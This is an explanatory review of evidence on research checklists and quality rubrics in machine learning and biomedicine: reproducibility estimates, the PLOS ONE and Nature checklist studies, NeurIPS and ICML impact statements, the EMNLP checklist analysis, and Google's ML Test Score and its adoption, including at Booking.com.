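The 64% at the end matches the 64% at the start by coincidence. The remaining 9% of papers used private datasets, which had no success rate, and they add nothing to the total.

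The two success rates come from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. The team chose 30 highly cited papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the original authors. They reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that had both code and data available, and 5 of the 15 that had only data.

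With so few papers, the true rates could be very different. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and 15% to 58% for papers with only data. The estimate for 2024 would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their ranges and 78% if both were at the top. If the team had failed on one more of the seven papers with code, the estimate would have dropped from 64% to 55%.

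The estimate also depends on what counts as success. Gundersen and colleagues counted a paper as partly reproduced if at least one of its experiments led to the same conclusion, even if others failed. One of the six successes with code was partial, as were four of the five without code. Counting only full successes lowers the estimate for 2024 to 48%. A full success required agreement only on the experiments the team managed to complete, which for one of the papers with code was 1 of 10.

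Other replication attempts had quite different success rates. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde used the open code and data of eight language-processing papers and succeeded with only 25%. Edward Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code, nearly twice the 33% in the formula. These studies chose their papers differently and defined success differently, so neither figure can simply replace the ones that Coakley and colleagues used, but they show how little is known about the rates behind the estimate.

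Coakley and colleagues also assumed that the rates stayed the same from 2014 to 2024 and at all five conferences. Papers from 2012 to 2016 may be a poor guide to recent ones, which often use much larger models. Highly cited papers may also be easier to reproduce than most. The researchers call the estimate highly uncertain. The estimate shows that the mix of papers has shifted towards the kind that Gundersen and colleagues reproduced more often, but it doesn't show that more findings can now be reproduced.

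Adding a link to code does not necessarily make a paper reproducible. Authors who share code may have done more careful work in the first place. Still, there is good reason to think the code itself helps, since it settles details that the text leaves vague. More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously.

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded what went wrong in each attempt, which gives some idea of which checklist items matter. Five papers named a dataset that differed from the version available online, and four did not explain how the data were split. The team could not reproduce any of these papers. Missing hyperparameters, which every major checklist asks about, had no clear connection with failure. The team also concluded that hardware details were unimportant. These findings come from only 22 papers, too few to establish which items a checklist should include.

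Still, that result fits poorly with the trends at the conferences. Hardware reporting grew faster at all five after they introduced a checklist or guideline. Reporting of data splits grew faster only at NeurIPS. It became less common at the other four, falling by 3.15 points a year at AAAI and 2.24 points a year at IJCAI, where it had been improving. The size of the decline is uncertain because Gemini was less reliable on this item and sometimes gave a paper a lower score for not using a validation set (data set aside for tuning the model).

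### A randomised trial at PLOS ONE

Biomedical researchers have tested checklists with study designs that machine learning conferences have rarely used. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes IICARus, a trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*. The trial tested the checklist that accompanies the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal experiments.

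Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research to two groups. The journal handled 844 in the usual way. For the other 845, it emailed the authors to say that they had to complete the checklist before the manuscript could go further, and asked them to give the page where they addressed each item. Authors who ignored the first request received a second. If they ignored that too, the journal let the manuscript through, but it had not told them in advance that it would.

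The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the ordinary group and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained assessors judged each paper's compliance with 38 parts of the guidelines without knowing which group it belonged to, and a third resolved their disagreements.

No paper in either group met all the relevant requirements. The typical paper met 36.8% of them without the checklist and 39.5% with it. After correction for the number of tests, only one of the 38 parts showed a statistically significant improvement. That part covers how the animals were kept, such as their food, water and lighting.

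| What the paper reported | Ordinary handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| How the animals were kept | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| How they calculated the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Which animals they excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Whether those measuring the results knew which animals had received which treatment | 18.8% | 19.2% |

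The last four rows bear most on whether the findings can be trusted. Hair and colleagues compared these four separately but did not test the differences for significance, because they had not planned this analysis in advance. The 12-point difference in reporting random assignment looks too large to be due to chance when taken alone, but it is one of many comparisons in the study.

The checklist may have had other effects that the trial was too small to detect. The researchers planned for enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, so they could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points. Reporting was better in the checklist group for 29 of the 38 parts, worse for six and the same for three. The parts are not independent, but the pattern fits a small general improvement better than no improvement. The checklist also caused delays, with the typical manuscript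 waiting 13 days for an academic editor, compared with 9 in the ordinary group.

The result also did not depend on authors who failed to fill in the form. Only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group lacked a completed one, and excluding them made little difference. Most of the information was still missing. Nobody compared the completed forms with the manuscripts at any stage, and Hair and colleagues think this may be why the checklist achieved so little.

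### Nature's compulsory checklist

The Nature journals had a more encouraging result. From May 2013, they required life-science authors to complete a checklist when revising their manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 223 articles from before the change with 225 from after it, along with articles from other journals matched by date and topic. The main outcome was how many papers on animal experiments reported all four of these items: random assignment, blinding (keeping those who measure the results unaware of the treatment), a sample-size calculation, and exclusions.

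Hair and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Nature study, summarise the result as a significant improvement in reporting compared with the other journals. The matched articles make this more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers had also committed to the design in advance. *Protocol for a retrospective, controlled cohort study* (Cramond, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) set it out nearly three years before the results appeared. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and the Nature journals could have changed in other ways that the other journals did not.

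A smaller comparison shows why control journals matter, since without one it would be easy to give a checklist all the credit for better reporting. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* covers articles from 2013 and 2015 in *Nature*, which had introduced a checklist, and *Cell*, which served as the control. Reporting of the animals' sex improved when the researchers combined data from the two journals, but the change was not statistically significant in either journal alone, although *Nature* came close (p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that the checklist was unlikely to be the only cause.

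The trial at *PLOS ONE* and the study of the Nature journals tested different forms in different circumstances, so their results can both be right. At *PLOS ONE*, authors were asked to complete the form before peer review and could still proceed after ignoring the request twice. The Nature journals made the form compulsory at the revision stage, when authors were close to publication in a prestigious journal and had a strong reason to satisfy the editor.

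The NeurIPS checklist is compulsory, like the one at the Nature journals, but nobody has to compare the form with the paper, which is also the case at *PLOS ONE*.

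## What happened when checklists asked about ethics and social risk?

In 2020 NeurIPS went beyond reproducibility and required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The rule resembled a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists that peer reviewers consider the harm research might lead to.

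The NeurIPS broader impact section was free prose and did not count towards the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section did not apply to them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers were unclear about the stakes. They said in their FAQ that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds. About 9% of submissions left the section out, but accepted papers had to include it in the final version.

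### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or one short paragraph, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, from the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

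To estimate how many authors had opted out, the researchers assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt, whatever it said, and read the 361 shorter ones. They counted 185 opt-outs, about 10% of the total. Of these, 45 were borderline, as were another 29 that they counted as real attempts, so the share could reasonably be anywhere from 7% to 11%. The opt-out rate was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications. The rule clearly got people to write something, since three quarters of the theory papers had some kind of statement even though their authors had been told they could skip it.

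Ashurst and colleagues also counted words related to "positive" and "negative", which appeared an average of 4.6 and 3.6 times per statement. They call this a crude measure. An author who mentions a use in healthcare, for example, probably means it as a benefit but may use none of the words on the list.

To better understand the content, Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and grouped passages by theme, stopping when further statements added little new.

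| Consequence | Share of the 300 statements | How authors mostly discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | As a technical improvement |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Both as discrimination and as statistical error |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | As a technical improvement or limitation |
| Privacy | 19.3% | As an effect on society |
| Generalisability (whether a method works on other problems) | 15.3% | As a technical improvement |
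| Environment | 10% | As an effect on society |
| Jobs and productivity | 6.3% | As an effect on society |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% | As an effect on society |

Many authors used their statements to restate their paper's selling points. Efficiency was the most common theme, and some who raised it didn't say how a faster method would help anyone. Some statements listed only benefits, while others ended with a brief warning, for example that any reinforcement learning method (one in which a program learns by trial and error) might have military uses. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements left out harms, so it is hard to say how one-sided the statements were as a group. Nearly two thirds of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare.

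In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers about how they had written their broader impact statements. They advertised the anonymous survey on Slack, email lists and social media, and received 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. Of those 37, 31 had written the statement without help from outside the author team, and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters believed that the statements did not affect which papers were accepted.

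Some respondents valued being made to think about the effects of their research. Others saw a bureaucratic burden, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", as authors looked to earlier papers for inspiration. A self-selected sample of 50 can't show how common each view was. But respondents reported spending little time on their statements, which fits the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found.

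### From a section to a question

After one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a question on its new paper checklist: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The 2021 programme chairs said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it.

The change made the discussions harder to find. In 2020, anyone could collect the statements by searching for a heading, but afterwards authors could put a sentence or two anywhere in the paper. Ashurst and colleagues warned that this would make it harder to monitor what researchers wrote. The discussion also began to count towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, but authors could fill it with more experiments.

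The new question was about harms, so authors could no longer answer by listing benefits. Those with nothing to say could also admit it honestly, whereas under the 2020 rule they had to claim that the section did not apply or write filler.

The current question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reproduces this question in its completed checklist. The guidelines list disinformation, surveillance and unfair decisions about particular groups as examples of harm. Under these guidelines, a paper on foundational research should mention a harmful application only if there is a direct path to it, and anyone who answers "no" or "N/A" should explain why.

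*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) honestly answers "no" to the checklist question about positive and negative impacts. The justification says that the introduction briefly covers one benefit, less p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result), and that the paper does not address negative impacts. A reader can easily confirm this but learns nothing about possible harms or why the paper leaves them out. The "yes" to the previous question, on whether the research follows the NeurIPS code of ethics, is even less informative because its justification only repeats that the research conforms to the code.

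More specific questions can work better, according to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023). It covers NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that used crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks such as labelling images. Few papers from 2018 and 2019 disclosed anything about research ethics. In 2020, when authors had to write broader impact statements, 12% disclosed what the workers were paid and 18% discussed review by an institutional review board, a committee that approves research on people. The 2021 checklist had explicit questions on both, and disclosure of pay rose sharply, but other disclosures did not rise significantly.

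So a precise question isn't always enough. Authors who paid crowdworkers know what they paid and can simply report the number. They may have been less sure whether hiring people to label images needed a review board's approval, or they may not have sought it. Something besides the checklist may have helped make pay reporting more common, though disclosures remained very rare at ICLR, whose code of ethics asked for fewer of them.

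### A ready-made sentence at ICML

ICML continued to require a written impact statement. For its 2026 conference, authors had to put it in a separate section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. Position papers, which argue for a point of view, were exempt because they should explain their impact anyway.

ICML gave authors two sentences to copy when the consequences of their work were the well-established ones of advancing machine learning. The first states that the work's goal is to advance the field. The second states that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

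The text saves authors from inventing consequences for a theorem, and it saves readers time. It also makes the statement close to a tick box, much as the survey respondent had predicted in 2020, because an author who has thought carefully and found nothing worth mentioning will submit the same 33 words as one who hasn't thought about it at all.

Ethics reviewers will see the stock text if someone later flags the paper, which gives ICML authors one reason to think before pasting it. The conference also began publishing each accepted paper's submitted version and anonymised reviews alongside the final version. Researchers could use these to check how often authors rely on the stock text and whether they replace it after a reviewer objects.

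### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

Authors at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, fill in a long form that includes a question about risk. EMNLP published the completed forms for its accepted 2025 papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed all 73,922 answers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* The answers came from 1,809 papers in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second track for papers that often have a narrower contribution or less exhaustive evaluation.

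The form has 23 questions. Five are general, such as whether the authors used human annotators, and each has more detailed questions beneath it. Authors who answer "yes" to a detailed question should point to the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" should explain why. "N/A" needs no explanation. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers, then checked 71 of the extracted forms against the originals by hand. They found three errors in 2,911 items, so any problems with the study probably come from how they interpreted the answers.

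The main results come from the main track alone.

| Result | Share | Out of | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers whose authors did not report discussing risks | 53% | 1,809 papers | 959 |
| Justifications for "no" that were blank or had at most ten words | 44.9% | 2,074 justifications | 930 |
| Blank justifications for "no" on the risk question | 17.1% | 223 answers | 38 |
| Forms with a "yes" under a general question answered "no" | 15.5% | 1,809 papers | 281 |

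Jinnath and Zhao describe 53% of authors as "dismissing" the risks of their work. But they report only 223 justifications for answering "no" to the risk question, about 12% of main-track papers. That leaves roughly 736 of the papers in that 53% unexplained. Their authors most likely chose "N/A", although the study does not confirm this.

If so, about three quarters of the 53% said the question did not apply to their paper. Some may have been right that their work posed no risk worth discussing. Others may have chosen "N/A" to avoid justifying a "no". The form makes the question mandatory for every paper, so the number of "N/A" answers would be a problem in either case, and researchers can't detect it by studying justifications for "no".

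A "no" can also be the correct answer. The question is whether the authors discussed risks, so those who left them out and say so have completed the form accurately, even if their work carries risks. We know only that the 17.1% did not discuss risks and did not say why, but Jinnath and Zhao describe them as claiming that their work carries none. There were only about 38 of these authors, or 2% of the main track.

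The 44.9% figure depends on a weak rule, which treats any justification of ten words or fewer as inadequate. One example of an explanation in Jinnath and Zhao's own appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail, while ICML's 33-word stock text would pass. The researchers acknowledge that a ten-word answer can be adequate and recommend assessing the justifications by hand. The 213 blank justifications are stronger evidence of carelessness than the 721 short ones, but they make up only about 10% of the 2,074.

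The study also gives inconsistent figures for contradictory answers, such as when authors say that they neither used nor created any data, code or models, then say that they documented them. The abstract reports such a contradiction in 6% of all checklists, but the body gives 15.5% for the main track and 18.1% for Findings. The combined rate must lie between those two figures, so 6% cannot be right for this measure. A breakdown by section supports the 15.5%.

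These contradictions are the clearest sign that many authors filled in the form carelessly, since at least one answer in each pair must be wrong. The general answer may well be the wrong one and the detailed answer correct. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the detailed questions whenever an author answers "no" to the general one. That would prevent contradictions, but an author who wrongly answered "no" could then not give the correct detailed answers.

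Jinnath and Zhao also found far fewer "yes" answers to the questions on human annotators than to those on experiments, and took this as evidence that authors neglect ethics. But a team that didn't use annotators has no consent procedure or pay to report, so the rates can't show neglect unless they exclude papers by such teams.

Some authors answered "yes" to discussing risks but pointed to a "Limitations" section that covered only technical shortcomings. So the share of main-track papers that discussed risks to other people was probably below the 47% whose authors could have answered "yes". We can't tell from the study whether the checklist raised or lowered that share, because the study didn't compare these papers with earlier ones or with papers from a similar conference.

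Its authors also recommend a minimum word count for justifications and closer scrutiny by reviewers when a paper does not discuss risks. A minimum would make justifications longer but not necessarily better, as ICML's stock text shows. Closer scrutiny is more promising because a reviewer can ask why an author thinks the question doesn't apply.

### Are authors the right people to predict harms?

Many respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey felt unqualified to judge the broader impact of their work. Machine learning researchers seldom have training in sociology or law, and a new optimisation method may end up in products that its inventors could not have foreseen. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an earlier worry that predictions of broader impact will be closer to "speculative fiction" than to useful warnings.

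Authors also have a stake in how they answer. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors may concentrate on minor risks, or on risks that don't threaten their own or their employer's interests. About 39% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry. Even academics without industry ties have little reason to tell reviewers that their paper might do harm.

But authors often know things about their methods that a general expert in ethics might miss. One of the 2020 statements explained that scores predicting disease from a person's genes could widen health disparities, because they are more accurate for people of European ancestry, whom most of the underlying studies recruited. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) also makes the moral argument that data scientists can no longer assume their research will benefit the world, and that writing about its effects is a way of accepting responsibility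 for them.

Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the statements. If they are meant to make researchers think about the consequences of their work, the researchers have to write them themselves, and doing so may be worth the time even if the predictions are mediocre. The predictions have to be good if the statements are meant to warn the public or stop harmful projects. The studies of the 2020 statements measured their length and topics but did not test whether the predictions came true.

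Authors can also bring in people with other expertise. The GPT-3 team included people whose main contribution was analyzing misuse and other harms, which helps explain why the paper's statement was unusually long. Few teams could do this for an ordinary conference paper.

Researchers who study the harms of AI don't necessarily examine their own work more closely than other researchers do. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) reviewed calls for papers from conferences in that field and found no apparent request for ethical considerations, limitations or impact statements at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. A related conference, FAccT, began encouraging authors to write "adverse impact statements" in 2024, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024).

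### What ethics reviewers add

NeurIPS introduced ethics reviewers alongside the 2020 statements. They can question what authors say about their own work and may know more about ethics than the authors or the technical reviewers. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with older forms of ethical review and concluded that specialists from other disciplines can improve such assessments.

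Ethics reviewers normally see a paper only after someone else has flagged it. Technical reviewers did the flagging at NeurIPS in 2020, and at ICML area chairs can flag papers too. So a harm that both the authors and the technical reviewers overlook will probably never reach the people best able to recognise it. Flagging may also discourage candour. Nanayakkara and colleagues think it plausible that the 2020 statements influenced which papers reviewers flagged. If so, an author who described a serious risk was more likely to face extra questions than one who wrote two vague sentences.

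ICML's *Research Ethics* page lists the grounds for flagging a paper, including bias, applications that threaten human rights, missing consent from participants, poor protection of personal data and possible breaches of the law. Several of these concern how the researchers did the work, which a reviewer can check more easily than a prediction about the work's effects. ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications, but they need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of a general-purpose method.

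ICML's ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers but cannot reject them. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, even if the science is excellent. Ethics review therefore prevents a few papers at most from being accepted, and the other flagged papers receive advice.

The advice also comes late. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors have finished the research by the time they submit to a conference. Institutional review boards and funders can intervene much earlier, although the boards usually review only research involving people or their data. In 2020, a group at Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review that covers wider effects on society. Researchers must complete it before they get access to their funding and begin the work, so they can still change the project in response.

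## What does Google's ML Test Score measure, and did engineering teams adopt it?

*The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, is a readiness rubric of 28 tests. It is based on years of work on systems such as the one that predicts which advertisements people will click. Engineers can use the rubric while they are building a system and for as long as it runs, whereas conference authors fill in their checklists after the research is finished.

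Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so they can work out the right output in advance and test for it. For example, a program that adds 20% tax to a £50 purchase must return £60. Nobody can write that kind of test for a model that predicts clicks, because its behaviour depends on the training data as much as on the code. Breck and colleagues compare training to compiling, which turns source code into a program that can run. In machine learning the source is the code plus the data, so the data need tests too. The trained model, like any finished program, needs monitoring and a way to restore an earlier version.

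### The 28 tests

The rubric has four groups of seven tests. It leaves out general good software practices, which teams still need. Each test is a statement that should be true. The team checks it as often as possible and fixes the system if it is false. A "feature" in the table is a single input to the model, such as a user's country.

| Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
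| A schema records what values each feature should take | Colleagues review every model specification and store it in a repository | Training twice on the same data gives the same model | The team hears about changes in the systems it depends on |
| Every feature improves the predictions | Scores in development track results with real users | Unit tests cover the model specification | Incoming data fit the schema |
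| No feature costs more than it is worth | The team has tuned all hyperparameters | An automated test runs the whole pipeline | Features have the same values in training and live service |
| Features obey the project's rules, such as a ban on using age | The team knows how ageing affects the model | An automated check approves each model before it goes live | Models are not too old |
| The data pipeline protects privacy | A simpler model is no better | Engineers can trace the computation for a single example | Calculations produce no invalid numbers |
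| The team can add features quickly | The model works well enough for important subgroups | New models first handle a small share of live traffic (a "canary") | Speed and memory use have not worsened |
| Tests cover all the code that creates features | The team has considered whether the model treats groups of users fairly | Engineers can quickly restore an earlier model | Predictions on live data have not worsened |

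Several of these tests overlap on purpose. For example, a schema might require an adult's height to be between one and ten feet. If a data supplier switches from feet to centimetres, a height of 170 will trigger an alert. But if the supplier switches to metres, the same height becomes 1.7, which is within the allowed range and triggers no alert. The team would have to notice that the average had dropped or hear about the change from the supplier, which is why the monitoring tests begin with notification.

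The third monitoring test looks for training/serving skew, a difference between the feature values a model learned from and the values it receives in live service. Separate code often produces these two sets of values, because training code has to be flexible and live code has to be fast. Suppose an online shop predicts what customers will buy from the number of orders they placed last month. The training code leaves out returned orders, but the live code counts them. For a customer who placed five orders and returned three, the model learned from a 2 but now receives a 5. Nothing crashes, but the shop's predictions get worse for people who return things.

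To catch this, the team records a sample of live inputs and compares them with the training values for the same cases. The values should be identical, so the team counts how many features differ and in how many cases. A team that can't match individual cases can compare averages and the share of missing values instead, although errors in opposite directions may cancel out.

Overall accuracy can also hide a failure in one subgroup. A new model might be 1% more accurate worldwide but 50% less accurate in one country. Breck and colleagues suggest limiting each important subgroup's error rate at release, and how much that rate can change from the previous version.

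### How the score works

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand, as long as it documents and distributes the results. It gets a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each of the four groups of tests has a subtotal between 0 and 7, and the final score is the lowest subtotal.

| Final score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | More of a research project than a production system |
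| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at production readiness, which may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, though the team may be able to automate more |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

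Imagine a team that detects credit card fraud. It has prepared its launch carefully but hardly watches the live system.

| Group | Automated tests | Manual tests | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Model | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The final score is min(5.5, 5, 6, 1) = 1, so the system may have serious holes. The average is about 4.4, which falls in the band for mission-critical systems, even though the team might not notice for weeks that a data source had failed. Automating the two manual monitoring tests would raise the final score to 2, but automating another data test would not change it.

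Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four groups important and wanted teams to work on each. They admitted that the minimum can hide an individual engineer's contribution, and didn't know how that would affect adoption.

The final score is the lowest of the group scores, so neglecting a whole group lowers it, but a team can skip a single test and still score well. Every test in a group is worth the same, because priorities differ between teams. A team could skip the check for training/serving skew, which Breck and colleagues call perhaps the most important test, and still get 6, an "exceptional" score, by automating the other six monitoring tests and scoring at least 6 in the other groups. Teams also earn points for running a test and recording the result, whatever the result is. The score measures how thoroughly a team tests its system, which is only indirect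 evidence that the system works.

What a score means depends on which version produced it. *What's your ML Test Score?* (2016), an earlier workshop paper, gave one point for a manual test and a second for automating it. A 6 on that scale meant "reasonably tested".

### What Google's teams had left untested

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams from across Google and scored their systems. On most tests, at least half the teams earned some credit. But none of the 28 tests had been adopted by more than 80% of the teams, even though Google took software testing seriously.

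The check for training/serving skew is hard to build and was among the least common, although this kind of error had caused production problems for many teams. Automated tests of the whole pipeline were also much less common than most other tests, and teams that had one often tested serving but not training, which tended to be a collection of scripts and manual steps. Canaries were common, mostly because the teams' release software made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again.

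Several teams had gaps because they assumed that the larger service supplying their data, or the engineers of a larger system using their predictions, would catch any errors. Either might miss a problem that affected only the smaller team.

The interviews also revealed problems that the teams hadn't noticed. One team found that a thousand-line file that created all its features had no tests. Another realised it couldn't tell if its worldwide service was giving bad predictions in a single country. A team working on speech was confident that its system couldn't be biased, because "we just get vectors of numbers". The interviewers asked if it worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and after a long pause the team agreed that something needed fixing. The team would probably have kept its first answer if it had been filling in a form alone.

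The rubric motivated one team to write tests for its feature code, and others to automate checks they had been doing by hand. So it changed what some engineers did, at least when an interviewer who could ask follow-up questions administered it. The evidence consists of anecdotes that the rubric's designers selected. The designers report no second round of scores and no failure rates. They did compare the score bands with people's impressions of some of Google's systems, and found that the two broadly agreed.

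Google also created a programme called ML Test Certified to help teams improve. It modelled the programme on a scheme for ordinary software that Breck and colleagues describe as a strong success, but they don't report how many teams the new programme certified.

### Is there evidence of use outside Google?

Many engineers have read about the rubric. Full Stack Deep Learning's engineering course includes a lesson on it, *ML Test Score* (2019). *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) recommends a scorecard of this kind for reviewing a project before it joins existing production systems. *Project smells* (2022), a paper about a tool for checking the quality of machine learning code, explains the scoring as background. Teaching and citation spread the idea, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used it to score a real system.

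*Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring use. The researchers compiled 29 practices and asked members of machine learning teams how fully their team followed each one. They ranked the practices by adoption, based on 313 usable responses. They cite the 2016 or 2017 version of Google's rubric as a source for six of the practices.

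| Practice | Adoption rank out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Use continuous integration (building and testing the software automatically whenever the code changes) | 16 |
| Check that input data are complete, balanced and well distributed | 18 |
| Review each other's training scripts | 20 |
| Enforce fairness and privacy | 21 |
| Test all code that extracts features | 23 |
| Run automated regression tests, which check that changes have not broken anything | 27 |

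All six are in the bottom half. Some practices that resemble the rubric's tests but came from other sources ranked higher, including monitoring deployed models (12th), automatic rollback (13th) and checks for skew (17th). Even a low-ranked practice can be fairly common. Sanity checks on outside data ranked 22nd, yet 34% of respondents said their team did them mostly or completely, and 66% at least partially.

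These figures may be too high. The researchers first sent the survey to their own contacts and to people who had written about the practices, and asked them to pass it on, so the respondents were probably keener on good engineering than most. The researchers also didn't ask about Google's rubric, so a team that tests its feature code may have got the idea elsewhere or worked it out itself.

Serban and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their team's software. A simple statistical model predicted these ratings from six practices, including code review and regression tests, and explained 71% of the variation in answers that weren't used to fit it. The association is strong, but the same person rated both the practices and the software, and someone who is proud of their team will tend to rate both generously. The researchers acknowledge that they hadn't established whether the perceived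 effects were real.

Reading the code avoids this problem. Openja, Khomh and colleagues examined the tests in 11 open-source projects by hand for *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023). They found that engineers tested 17 properties, such as correctness, efficiency and fairness, but tested only 20% to 30% of them frequently. Tests of security and privacy were rare in every kind of system they studied.

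*Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) cites a larger but cruder count, in which 65% of Python machine learning projects used at least one testing library. One trivial test is enough for a project to be counted. Public code is also poor evidence of live monitoring, which makes up a quarter of Google's rubric, because many open-source projects never run a service of their own.

### A company-wide score at Booking.com

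The travel company Booking.com has published the most detailed account of scoring machine learning systems outside Google. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) describes a 25-item assessment that the company applied to its hundreds of systems. The assessment is a related rubric with its own scoring, and its designers used the ML Test Score and other published lists to check that it was complete.

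Each item scores 0 if the system meets the full requirement, 1 for a small gap and 2 for a large one. The quality score is

100 × (1 − total gap points / 50),

where 50 is the worst possible total. One of the published example reports shows a system with two large gaps, untested code and a manual pipeline, and four small ones. That makes 8 points, and a quality score of 84. But the company also gives each system a maturity level from 1 to 5, and certain items are compulsory at each level. With no unit tests, this system was stuck at level 1, when the company expected level 5 of anything so critical to the business. The maturity level does much the same job as Google's minimum, in that strengths elsewhere can't make up for an essential gap.

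Software fills in most of the assessment every month from a central register of systems, so the scores depend less on teams' opinions of their own work. Department heads receive a monthly report comparing their systems with the company average.

Castelli and colleagues report that scores rose steadily, that the number of very poor systems shrank, and that every system in the voluntary rollout improved. There was no comparison group, and some of the company-wide rise may have come from deleting systems. The company ran experiments on old systems with no clear owner and removed dozens that proved not worth keeping. Removing low-scoring systems raises the average even if the rest don't improve.

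However, the deletions themselves cut costs, and some of the experiments showed that the business did better without the old system. The reviews also led to faster training. One team cut its training time from seven hours to less than one, with no loss of performance.

The most instructive case is a model that suggested departure airports. When one of its data sources failed, the model began recommending the most popular airport every time. Three teams shared responsibility for the model and its data, and nobody clearly owned the problem. A review found gaps in monitoring, testing and ownership. Castelli and colleagues argue that filling those gaps could have exposed the fault earlier, which seems right, although they made the argument after the failure.

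They also noticed that old, low-scoring systems had lost business value, while high-scoring ones had kept theirs. Causation could run in either direction, since a company will put more effort into maintaining systems that make money. They don't report how often live systems failed before and after the rollout. The closest they come is an item that records only whether a system keeps its share of failed pipelines below a limit.

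No published study appears to have tested whether a higher ML Test Score, or a higher score on a similar rubric, leads to fewer failures in live service.

### Scores for language-model applications

Google wrote its rubric mainly for teams that train their own models on labelled examples and update them continuously. Many teams now build on a language model that another company trained, and several of the tests don't suit their systems well. Booking.com had to adapt its assessment for such systems. For example, teams that can't retrain a model on fresh data have to update their evaluation data instead. Monitoring is also harder, because people often have to judge the outputs by hand.

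*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) presents a score for language-model applications. Unlike Google's rubric, which scores how much testing a team does, this score measures how the application performed in a test run. It is a weighted average of measures such as cost, speed, policy compliance and whether answers are faithful to their sources. A run that violates policy can't pass, however high its average, but a high average can still hide weaknesses in other measures.

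A missing measurement can also raise the harness's score, whereas a test that nobody runs earns no points under Google's ML Test Score. Suppose four equally weighted measures come out at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for a score of 0.75. If nobody takes the last measurement, the formula averages the other three and the score rises to 0.9. The harness lists missing measurements next to the score, but a manager who looks only at the number won't see them.

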